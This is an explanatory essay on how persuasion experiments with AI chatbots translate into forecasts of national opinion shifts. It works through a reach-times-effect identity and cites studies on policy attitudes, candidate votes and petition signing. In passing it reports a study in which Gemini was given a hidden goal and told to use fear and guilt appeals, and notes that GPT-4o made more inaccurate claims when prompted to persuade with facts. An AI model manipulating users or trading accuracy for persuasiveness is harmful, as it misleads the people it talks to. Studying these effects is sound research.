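# From persuasion experiments to forecasts of AI's influence on public opinion

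## The quantities that link an experiment to a forecast

Persuasion experiments measure how far a message changes what people think. Many recent ones use AI assistants, and a few minutes of conversation often moves participants by several points. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe one case in which likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, on a 100-point scale, after about six minutes with a chatbot built to favour her. A forecaster instead wants to know how far the opinion of a whole country will move as people take more of their political questions to these assistants.

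The quickest way to get a forecast from an experiment is to multiply the measured effect by the share of the population exposed, but this relies on questionable assumptions. Suppose a short conversation with an assistant raises support for a policy from 50% of participants to 60%, a rise of 10 percentage points (pp), and 20% of adults have such conversations. Multiplying 10 pp by 0.2 gives a 2 pp rise in national support, or 4 million changed answers among 200 million adults. Identifying the assumptions behind this forecast requires knowing what the 10 pp represents.

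### What the experiment measures

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to groups, give one group a message, give another something irrelevant or nothing, and then ask everyone the same questions. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* (EGAP is a network of researchers who run political experiments) explains that when groups are formed at random, a difference in their answers reflects the difference in what they saw, plus some random noise. The average difference between the groups' answers is the treatment effect.

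Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran a typical persuasion experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They recruited 5,198 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to argue that immigrants without legal status should qualify for in-state college tuition. Others watched a video on an unrelated subject. Agreement with the tuition proposal was about 13 percentage points higher in the chatbot group right afterwards, and about 5 points higher about a month later.

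Those percentage points count people on a yes-or-no measure, so 13 points means that 13 more people out of every hundred agreed. Chen and colleagues also averaged three related questions on a five-point agreement scale, where the effect was 0.363 scale points at first and 0.206 after five weeks. Because a five-point scale has four steps, these equal about 9 and about 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. These points measure how far the average answer moved, which can happen without anyone switching from disagreeing to agreeing. The two measures also faded at different rates, with about 38% of the yes-or-no effect remaining at the follow-up, compared with 57% of the scale effect. Some of that difference may come from the two extra questions in the average, but a forecaster who combines the starting effect from one measure with the rate of fading from the other will get a number that doesn't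 correspond to either measure.

Everyone in the chatbot group was given the chatbot to talk to, which researchers call forced exposure, so the treatment effect describes people who have had the conversation. This is true even with a nationally representative sample, because representative sampling does not make the participants' experience typical. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) compared survey experiments with two real government announcements carrying similar facts, and found no discernible effect of the announcements except among people who had encountered the same facts in the news. It concluded that survey experiments produce effects that can be expected in particular subgroups, but not necessarily in the whole population.

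A 1998 canvassing experiment in New Haven shows the difference between the effect on everyone a campaign targets and the effect on those it reaches. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a review of field evidence, report that turnout was 44.8% among voters whom nobody tried to visit and 47.2% among those on the canvassers' list, a gain of 2.4 pp. But the canvassers made contact with only 27% of the households on the list. If the visits had no effect on the rest, the effect on the households they reached was about 9 pp. A forecaster who applied the 9 pp to the whole city would overestimate the gain by a factor of nearly four. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* raises the same problem in research on digital content, where most studies measure the effect per person and leave out how many people see the message.

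### Receiving a message and accepting it

Political scientists often describe this gap with a model that John Zaller developed in the early 1990s, most fully in his book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In the model, a message changes someone's opinion only if they first receive it, meaning they come across it and understand it, and then accept it. *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Magazinnik, gives Zaller's axioms for each step. The more engaged people are with an issue, the more messages about it they receive. People also tend to resist arguments that clash with their existing leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash.

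Attentive people therefore hear more messages but also resist them more. The invented figures below illustrate how this affects a forecast for a population divided into three equal groups.

| Attention to politics | Chance of receiving the message | Chance of accepting it once received | Share changed in ordinary life |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Middling | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Low | 10% | 50% | 5% |

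Forced exposure sets the whole "receiving" column to 100%. A survey experiment on these people would find an average effect of 30 pp, with the largest effect among the inattentive. In ordinary life, the average effect is just under 10 pp, and the inattentive move least. Multiplying the survey average by average reception (30 pp times 50%) gives 15 pp, which is still about 50% too high because it ignores that the people easiest to persuade are the hardest to reach.

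*How citizens acquire information and convert it into public opinion*, a chapter of Zaller's 1992 book, defines a "consideration" as any reason that might push someone to one side of an issue. Two further axioms are that people answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind, and that recent ones come to mind first. Someone who has just spent six minutes with a chatbot will therefore think of its arguments first, which may explain part of an immediate treatment effect.

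*The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) tested Zaller's model on the 1988 Canadian election, which the parties fought over free trade with the United States. The reception step did reasonably well. Among the most politically aware third of voters, 65% knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, against 30% of the least aware third. The acceptance step did badly, because aware voters were no better than others at matching their opinion on free trade to their general leanings. This is one election, though the paper cites a study of thirteen other cases with broadly similar results. Zaller's model is useful for forecasting because it separates receiving a message from accepting it. His account of who resists has weaker support, and nothing below relies on it.

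### Six premises

Written out as an argument, the multiplication of 10 pp by 20% needs all of the following to be true.

1. The outcome in the survey is the outcome that the forecast is about.
2. The conversation has the same effect outside the survey as in it.
3. As many people have such conversations as the forecaster supposes.
4. The effect lasts until the date that matters, or repeated conversations build it up.
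5. Nothing offsets the effect, and the same people would not have arrived at the same opinion without the AI.
6. The assistants push in one direction.

The premise about outcomes is easy to overlook because surveys ask about policies, while forecasts tend to be about votes. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, treats the gap between policy opinions and votes as a serious problem for his own earlier model. He cites work by Gabriel Lenz showing that party supporters readily adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but then give those positions little weight when choosing whom to vote for. Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, makes the general point that behaviour does not always follow from attitudes.

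Whether the effect holds outside the survey depends on external validity, which is how far a result carries over to other people, settings, messages and outcomes. The usual worry is that experiments exaggerate effects. Barabas and Jerit quote the political scientist Donald Kinder, who wrote that experiments sidestep "an inattentive audience, lost in the affairs of private life." Experiments can also understate effects. According to EGAP's guide, if participants met the arguments before the study, the control group has in effect had the treatment and the measured difference is too small.

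As for direction, a campaign designs its chatbot to favor one side. Ordinary assistants aren't instructed to favor a side, and they may not all lean the same way. Druckman, following the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, defines persuasion to include only intentional efforts to influence someone, so an accidental lean would not count as persuasion, though it would still move opinion.

### The identity

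Each premise can fail by degrees, so it helps to replace the yes-or-no list with quantities:

**Population shift = R × L × D × A × C**

- L is the survey effect: the immediate treatment effect of one exposure, in a stated direction, on a stated outcome.
- D, the deflator, is the effect of the same message on people who meet it in ordinary life, divided by L. Barabas and Jerit describe the reverse of this, an "inflation parameter" that other researchers proposed because a survey makes a message easier to take in than real life does.
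- A, the accumulation factor, is the effect present on the date of interest divided by the immediate effect of one exposure. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, note that researchers and pundits have generally accepted both that the effects of partisan media fade after one exposure and that several exposures add up. Fading alone puts A below 1. Building up can take it above 1, depending on the dose, meaning how many conversations people have, how long and how far apart.
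- C, the counterfactual factor, is the share of the effect left after opposing messages have had their say and after subtracting what people would have taken from whatever they would have used in place of the AI.
- R, reach, is the share of the population that meets the relevant AI content in the period.

The formula is true by construction. L times D is the effect of one exposure in ordinary life. Multiplying by A adjusts that effect to the right date, and multiplying by C keeps only the part that the AI added. People outside R are assumed to be unaffected, so multiplying by R averages the effect over the whole population. That assumption makes the estimate too low if users repeat an assistant's arguments to friends who don't use it. The problem in the table of attentive and inattentive voters goes away as long as D describes the people counted in R, including how open they are to persuasion,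 rather than the average citizen.

In the opening calculation, R is 0.2, L is 10 pp, and D, A and C are all 1. Setting each of those three to one half, purely to show the arithmetic, lowers the result from 2 pp to 0.25 pp, even though no single halving looks drastic.

The sign of L represents the premise about direction. Suppose 12% of adults use an assistant that moves them 10 pp one way and another 8% use one that moves them 10 pp the other way. The total reach is 20%, but the population shift is 1.2 minus 0.8, or 0.4 pp. No factor represents the premise about outcomes. If the survey measured views on a policy and the forecast is about votes, the forecaster needs a separate estimate of how changes in those views affect votes.

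### Counting the same thing twice

The factors are easy to define but hard to keep separate when estimating them. Inattention causes the most trouble because it can enter through both D and R. Chen and colleagues estimated what a video would achieve as a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip. They cut the survey effect to 1% of its size, largely because participants had been required to watch and told to pay careful attention. They then multiplied the result by the 42 million people to whom YouTube could show the advertisement. This calculation is consistent because R includes people who look away and D accounts for their inattention. If they had counted only attentive viewers in R and kept the same D, they would have discounted for inattention twice.

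A forecaster can also count fading twice. Chen and colleagues started from the 5 pp that remained after a month, not the original 13 pp, so their starting figure already includes a month of decay. Using that 5 pp as L and then applying an A for the first month shrinks it again. Counting repetition twice inflates the forecast instead. R counts people. If a forecaster enters the number of conversations, someone who has ten conversations is counted ten times in R, and their repeated exposure is counted again in A.

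D and C overlap when D comes from a field experiment during a real campaign, because the other side's advertising has already reduced the measured effect. L and C can also overlap, depending on what the comparison group saw. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the comparison group watched something irrelevant, so L is the chatbot's effect relative to seeing nothing about the issue, and C has to subtract the effect that a newspaper or search engine would have had. If the group had read a newspaper article on the same issue, L would already include part of that subtraction.

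Economists have a close relative of the identity in the persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow use to compare studies. It estimates the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and are not already persuaded:

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups that take the action being measured, e_T and e_C are the shares that received the message, and y_0 is the share that would have taken the action without the message. In their example, mailers raise turnout by 1 pp, only 10% of the treatment group received one, and 80% would have voted anyway. The rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%, so a very persuasive mailer can produce only a small change in overall turnout.

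Rearranged, the formula gives the population difference as exposure times the persuasion rate times the share of people still open to persuasion. The five-factor identity has no separate term for that share, so a value of L measured on one issue may not hold for another. At a persuasion rate of 20%, a message adds 10 pp where half the public already agrees but only 4 pp where four-fifths do. The derivation assumes that exposure is random and that everyone has the same persuasion rate. *Identifying the effect of persuasion* (2023) proves that the usual measure does not, in general, estimate the causal persuasion rate for any subpopulation, so it is safer to treat it as a rough guide than as a fact about particular voters.

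### Average opinion, individual minds and election results

The identity gives the net change in an average or a share. A 10 pp rise in support may mean that 10 people in a hundred became supporters and nobody stopped being one, or that 25 became supporters and 15 stopped. Comparing two group averages cannot distinguish these cases. An assistant that moved every left-leaning user further left and every right-leaning user equally far right could change millions of minds and leave the population average unchanged. Zaller (1991) extended his model to two opposing streams of messages. As Dobrzynska and Blais summarise it, the extended model predicts that opinion polarises along party lines when a campaign is intense and evenly matched. Measuring polarisation would require a different quantity.

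A change in votes alters who wins an election only if it is large enough to overcome the winning margin. If 1% of voters switch from the leading candidate to the other, the margin shifts by 2 pp, because one side loses what the other gains. That would reverse a result of 50.4 to 49.6 but not one of 55 to 45. In a system of districts or states, the outcome also depends on where the switchers live. An election forecast also needs an estimate of changed votes, not just changed opinions. Chen and colleagues convert their YouTube estimate into 21,000 "net new votes", but they measured agreement with a proposal about college tuition, and a person can change their mind about tuition and still vote for the same party.

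## What AI persuasion experiments measure

Researchers have measured the survey effect, L, more often than any other factor in the identity, but their estimates for AI chatbots range from about 2 pp to more than 20 pp. Newer models and better instructions explain some of this spread. Much of the rest comes from what the researchers asked, whom they asked and what they compared the chatbot with, so a forecaster needs to know these choices before using an estimate.

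### Attitudes to policies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of one side, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

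A chatbot told only to be as persuasive as possible moved the average rating by 8.3 points. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points, the largest among the eight strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues report these effects in percentage points, but they are points on a rating scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

The fact-heavy prompt worked by producing more claims, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate under this prompt, compared with 78% under other prompts.

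The same paper reports much larger effects. Averaged over everything the researchers tried, the effect was 9.4 points for all participants and 15.2 points for those who initially disagreed with the statement. For a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, prompt, training and personal information about the user, the estimates were 15.9 and 26.5 points. The 26.5-point estimate applies only to people who initially disagreed and talked to this chatbot. Using it as L for a whole population would make L more than three times the effect of the basic prompt.

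L also changes when a company updates its product. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 8.6 points, and the March 2025 version had an effect of 11.8 points. The researchers attribute the difference to post-training, the tuning that a developer does after a model's main training on text. They estimate that using ten times as much computing power in the main training would add only about 1.6 points.

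In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against skilled people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Everyone communicated by text, and the control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. On the same kind of 0–100 scale, the AI moved people by about 14 points, the debaters by 8.3, the canvassers by 6.9 and randomly chosen members of the public by 4.7. After eight hours of coaching, with a tool that let them practise against the AI, the debaters moved people by 9.7 points.

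This AI effect is larger than the 8.3 points for the basic prompt in the 707-issue experiments, possibly because the models were newer, they used the fact-heavy prompt, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The choice of issues may also have mattered. Debaters voted for the ten positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and every other persuader then argued the same ten. Nobody chose the 707 issues for being easy to argue, so the average effect across them is a better guide to the effect on an issue picked at random.

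The AI's effect also depended on the speed and length of its replies. They averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it did no better than the coached debaters. A value of L estimated from long written replies may therefore be too high for an AI that answers in a sentence or two.

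In the same study, 48% of people who initially opposed the position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The 48% is very useful for comparing the AI with humans, but it can't be used as L. It isn't a treatment effect, because some opponents would have given a different answer the second time without any persuasion, and it leaves out everyone who already agreed or had no view.

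### What the chatbot is compared with

The 8.3- and 14-point effects of chatbot persuasion are both relative to no persuasion at all. Other comparisons give much smaller effects. In the 707-issue experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The conversation was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive, which implies effects of roughly 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation. The conversation therefore adds about 10 points if the person would otherwise have read nothing on the issue, but about 3 if they would have read a short AI-written article.

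Evidence on the advantage of conversation is mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) studied controversial issues in the United States and found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments deserve more weight for recent models because they were very large and found a similar advantage, 3.6 points, with GPT-4.5.

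For a political campaign, the relevant alternative to a chatbot may be an advertisement. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. All three researchers had worked on the earlier college-tuition experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the first of the two new experiments, some participants talked with a chatbot that argued for in-state tuition for immigrants without legal status. Others watched a 43-second campaign video for the same side, and a placebo group watched something unrelated.

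Chen and colleagues report each result both as the share of people supporting the proposal and as the average answer on a five-point agreement scale. The table converts the scale results to points out of 100.

| Comparison | Change in share supporting the proposal | Change in average agreement (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot against unrelated video | 20.3 pp | 14.2 points |
| Campaign video against unrelated video | 13.5 pp | 10.4 points |
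| Chatbot against campaign video | 6.8 pp | 3.8 points |

The same chatbots, participants and proposal give values of L from about 4 to about 20. Even in the comparison with the advertisement, the 6.8 pp includes the effect of spending more time on the subject, because the typical chatbot conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. The figure is suitable for a forecaster who expects people to have conversations of that length, but it doesn't isolate what the AI adds per minute.

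The 6.8 pp also already subtracts what the advertisement would have done. If the AI replaces that advertisement, C shouldn't subtract its effect again.

The measured effect also depends on who takes part. Chen and colleagues tested a second issue, with chatbots arguing against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, but a technical fault replaced the campaign video with a blank page. They instead used the video's effect from their earlier study, 9.7 pp, and reweighted that study's sample to resemble the new one, which differed slightly in age, politics and other characteristics. Reweighting lowered the estimate for the same video to 5.9 pp.

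### Points on a scale and people who switch

The minimum-wage results also show why scale points and changed answers need separate treatment. The chatbots raised the share of people who took their side by 20.3 percentage points on tuition and 13.6 on the minimum wage, so the effect on tuition was about 50% larger. But on the 100-point agreement scale, the two effects were nearly equal, at 14.2 points for tuition and 13.0 for the minimum wage.

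The likely reason is that people started from different positions on the two issues. Before the experiment, the average answer on tuition was 2.8 out of 5, close to the midpoint, so many people needed to move only a step or so to count as supporters. The average on raising the minimum wage was about 4.2, in favour, and the chatbot argued against it. Many participants could move a full step towards the chatbot's view and still support the rise, and a yes-or-no measure would not show that change.

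A forecaster who has only scale results therefore has no fixed rate for converting them into the share of people who switch. In these two cases, each scale point corresponded to about 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points of switching, but the ratio could be much lower on an issue where nearly everyone has a firm opinion.

In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. Averaged over both issues, the effects ranged from 11.8 pp for Grok 4 to 18.7 pp for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude moved people who opposed a policy towards supporting it by 26.2 pp, but moved supporters towards opposition by only 11.8 pp. The researchers caution that supporters and opponents are different groups of people, so the gap could come from the participants, the issues or the models. The design creates a larger problem for forecasts about the whole population, because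 people who ask an AI about politics may often get arguments they already accept, which leaves less room for their views to shift.

In this experiment, Chen and colleagues also found no overall advantage for the fact-heavy prompt across all the models on either issue. The prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect was 11.0 pp with it and 20.4 pp with a plain prompt. A forecaster shouldn't assume that a persuader who uses a published technique will get the published gain.

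### Candidates and votes

Attitudes to presidential candidates move less than attitudes to most policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. The 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters that Bailey and Torres describe comes from the US experiment, which used a scale from 0 (prefers Harris) to 100 (prefers Trump).

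In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an earlier version of the paper, one referee pointed out that a committed supporter can move from 100 to 98 without giving up much, and asked how many participants crossed 50. The published supplement addresses switching differently, by reporting whom people said they would vote for if the election took place that day.

| Candidate the chatbot supported | Gap between opposing chatbot groups | Change from before to after |
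|---|---|---|
| Harris (US) | 3.1 pp | 2.1 pp |
| Trump (US) | 2.2 pp | 1.4 pp |
| Carney (Canada) | 8.4 pp | 5.0 pp |
| Poilievre (Canada) | 9.8 pp | 7.2 pp |

The middle column compares people who talked to a chatbot supporting one side with people who talked to a chatbot supporting the other, so it isn't an ordinary treatment effect, although it looks like one. In the Harris row, the 3.1 pp combines the votes that the pro-Harris chatbot gained for her with the votes that the pro-Trump chatbot took away. A forecaster asking what happens if one campaign uses AI needs only one of those effects. The right-hand column comes closer to measuring that, but it has no control group, so it includes any other reason people answered differently the second time. For a US presidential election, 1.4 to 2.1 pp is a sensible estimate from this evidence, and 3.1 pp is too high.

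In Poland, where the supplement also compares opposing chatbots, the gaps were 9.5 pp for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 pp for Karol Nawrocki. The Canadian and Polish effects are two to four times the American ones. Familiarity with the candidates may explain part of the difference, but not all of it. Another referee noted that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics and that people often assume opinions of Trump in particular are hard to change. But Pierre Poilievre had led Canada's Conservatives for more than two years, and the chatbot supporting him produced the largest gap of the six. When the researchers told that chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, the change from before to after the conversation fell from 7.2 to 2.5 pp.

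Turnout is a separate outcome from candidate preference. Lin and colleagues asked US participants how likely they were to vote, and each candidate's supporters rated their likelihood about 2 points higher after talking to a chatbot that favored their candidate than after talking to one that favored the opponent. More than half of these supporters had started at 100%, so their ratings could not rise. Among those who started lower, the gap was 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters. In Canada, there was no significant effect of this kind. The US pattern suggests that a chatbot changes preferences mostly among people who oppose its candidate and raises enthusiasm mostly among those who already support that candidate, so a forecast based only on changes in preference would miss part of its effect on an election. Participants only reported their intentions, and Lin and colleagues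 did not observe whether they voted.

### Attitudes and actions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used a measure closer to behaviour, whether people signed a real petition. Across two experiments, 14,779 UK adults gave 17,950 responses. The treatment group talked to an AI about one of several petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and child poverty, while the control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic. To count as having signed, a participant had to open the petition's website, enter a name and email address, agree to receive emails and submit the form.

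The AI raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Signing had consequences outside the survey. The effects on donations were smaller. In the first experiment, participants gave about 8p more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

The researchers also found that the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects across 15 combinations of model and conversation type was 0.05, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In the second, the correlation across eight persuasion strategies was 0.18. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

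The first experiment shows how predicting actions from attitudes can go wrong. The fact-heavy prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are) and signing by about 12 percentage points. Other prompts raised support by only 0.07 standard deviations, but signing by about 13 points. A forecaster who inferred from the fact-heavy results that every 0.1 standard deviations of attitude change adds 6 points of signing would predict an increase of about 4 points for the other prompts, less than a third of the actual increase.

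The correlations are weak evidence. With only eight strategies, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Signing also varied little between strategies, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, which makes a relationship hard to detect. The ranking of the fact-heavy prompt is stronger evidence. In the second experiment, it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, while a prompt combining all the strategies got the most signatures.

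The correlation also compares versions of the AI, not individual people, so someone who comes to agree with a petition may well still be more likely to sign it. But the correlation weakens the case for using attitude results to judge which AI, prompt or format will affect behaviour most.

The mismatch may arise partly because attitudes and behavior change in different people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, while effects on signing were concentrated among those who did. Supporters had little reason to change their opinion, but they needed encouragement to act. This resembles the pattern for preferences and turnout in the US election experiment.

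A forecast of behaviour based on attitude data can therefore be too high if people change their minds but don't act, or too low if the AI gets existing supporters to act. Shrinking the attitude effect by a standard fraction corrects only the first error. The forecaster needs a value of L for the behaviour itself or, without one, a wide range that allows the effect on behaviour to be larger than the effect on attitudes.

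The petition result also doesn't give a value of L for votes. Participants could sign within minutes of the conversation and with very little effort, and the AI was asking for exactly that action. A vote may come weeks later and involves choosing between rivals. For voting, the petition result shows at most that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say. The study of debaters and canvassers also supports this. Participants could donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised giving by about 21p per person and the professional canvassers by about 7p.

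### Other subjects and countries

Most of this evidence comes from Britain and North America and concerns politics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investment decisions and health supplements with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in two conditions, and in one of them they also told it to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. The comparison group read one-sided arguments on flip cards, so this is another study in which the control group received some persuasion.

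On public policy, both versions of the AI changed beliefs more often than the flip cards did and got more people to say they would sign a petition, but they had no significant effect on donations. The AI was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the flip cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. The health cards took the form of reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may partly explain the AI's weaker results on health.

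Instructions to manipulate clearly changed what the model wrote but had much less effect on its success. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative technique when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. The two versions did not differ significantly in their effects on people's policy beliefs or actions, so counting manipulative messages is not a substitute for measuring L.

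Participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US on 22 of 24 comparisons. They strengthened their policy beliefs less often but were more willing to sign petitions and donate, so attitudes and actions again diverged. However, these tests pool the conditions and compare how often people in each country changed their beliefs or took an action, not how much difference the AI made relative to the flip cards. Indian participants might be more willing to sign petitions regardless of who asks. The finding is a good reason not to apply an L from Britain to India, but it doesn't provide an estimate of L for India.

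Akbulut and colleagues report their main effects as odds ratios, which also can't go directly into the identity. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Doubling the odds (an odds ratio of 2) raises a 50% chance to about 67%, a gain of 17 pp, but raises a 5% chance to about 9.5%, a gain of 4.5 pp. To get L, a forecaster has to know how often people in the comparison group took the action being measured.

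### Choosing which number to carry forward

A workable rule is to use the immediate effect on all participants, compared with a group that received nothing on the issue. The outcome measured should be the one closest to the outcome in the forecast, and the model, instructions and subject should be as close as possible to what people will encounter in ordinary life.

Each part of the rule prevents a particular error. Using all participants avoids applying an effect on opponents to people who already agree. Comparing the AI with no message means that only C accounts for whatever the AI replaces. Using the immediate effect means that only A accounts for later fading, which matters because the effects in the debater study had shrunk greatly when the researchers contacted participants months later. Matching the instructions avoids treating the best of several prompts as typical.

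Under the rule, a forecast of the average attitude to an unspecified policy would start from the 8.3 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found with the basic prompt across a wide range of issues. The 14 points from the debater study suit a forecast about a well-resourced persuader that uses a strong model and chooses which issues to argue. For stated votes, the better starting point is 1.4 to 2.1 pp between very well-known US candidates and 5 to 7 pp in an election like Canada's. A forecast about petitions can use 13 to 20 pp. All of these figures come from chatbots instructed to persuade, so none of them is a value of L for an ordinary assistant answering an ordinary question.

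The choice of L changes the estimate even before the other factors are applied. If 20% of adults talk to a persuasive chatbot about a policy, an L of 8.3 points gives an R × L of about 1.7 points across the population. Using the 26.5 points for opponents who talked to the most persuasive chatbot gives 5.3 points.

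## Influence from assistants that are not told to persuade

When people ask an assistant about rent control or a party's tax plans, it usually hasn't been told to persuade them. A forecast about everyday use therefore needs a value of L estimated from ordinary answers, which is probably smaller than the values above.

The sign of this L is also harder to know, because the forecaster has to find out the assistant's default lean on each issue, meaning which way its answers push people. Getting the sign wrong can produce a larger error than getting the size wrong. Suppose an assistant reaches 40% of adults and moves them 3 points towards a policy, so that R × L is +1.2 points. A forecaster who halves the effect is wrong by 0.6 points, while one who has the right size but the wrong sign is wrong by 2.4. A forecaster who is only 60% sure that the lean favours the policy should expect an average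 shift of about 0.2 points towards it, with a 40% chance of a shift the other way.

### Experiments with ordinary answers

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, asked 616 people in the UK to rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. Some then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. In one group, the model had no assigned stance. In two others, the researchers told the model to hold one of the two positions but did not tell it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded a short statement of their own views, so thinking about the subject can't alone explain the results.

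The model with no stance moved people 3.7 points out of 100 (0.37 scale points) towards "not far enough", with a margin of error from about 1 to 6 points. It moved them 9.6 points in that direction when told to hold that position, and 3.8 points towards "too far" when told to hold the opposite one.

The model was far more effective on one side than on the other when compared with the control group. But compared with the model that had no stance, the instructions to argue "too far" and "not far enough" made more similar differences, of 7.5 and 5.9 points. These figures are the better ones for forecasting what happens when a developer changes an assistant's lean, because users would otherwise have talked to the default version.

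In the Yale study *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 that called for courses on ethnic minorities. They read either Wikipedia's summaries or summaries that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a default, liberal or conservative version. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

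| Summary | Average opinion (1–5) | Difference from Wikipedia, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 2.5 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 5 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | 3 more conservative |

The default effect is less certain than the headline result suggests. If the four groups were about equal in size, the effect could be anywhere from just above zero to nearly 5 points, given the margin of error. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no significant default effect in any group, and in a further analysis they found moderate evidence that there was none.

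The choice of events probably also raised the estimate. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Karell expected no effect for famous events such as the September 11 attacks, because people already hold firm views about them. But the 2.5 points already exclude the effect Wikipedia would have had, so that effect shouldn't be subtracted again in C.

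Both experiments used GPT-4o and topics on which it leaned one way. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) was broader, with 4,088 Americans, 65 policy proposals and six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Half of the proposals concerned chatbots. Three-quarters of the participants discussed a proposal with a model given only minimal instructions, and the rest talked to a model about travel.

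About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On questions about US politics, the typical participant's answer moved by 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 10. Neither figure can serve as L. The 0.94 measures the size of the change regardless of direction, so moves up and down both add to it, and it includes changes that would have happened anyway. The average effects were modest compared with those in the 707-issue experiments with chatbots told to persuade.

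The study is more useful for predicting the direction of opinion change. Its 65 proposals came from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses an issue before answering again. The AI conversations tended to move opinions in the same direction as the polls had. A deliberative poll therefore gives forecasters some evidence about which way ordinary assistants will move opinion on an issue, even without testing them.

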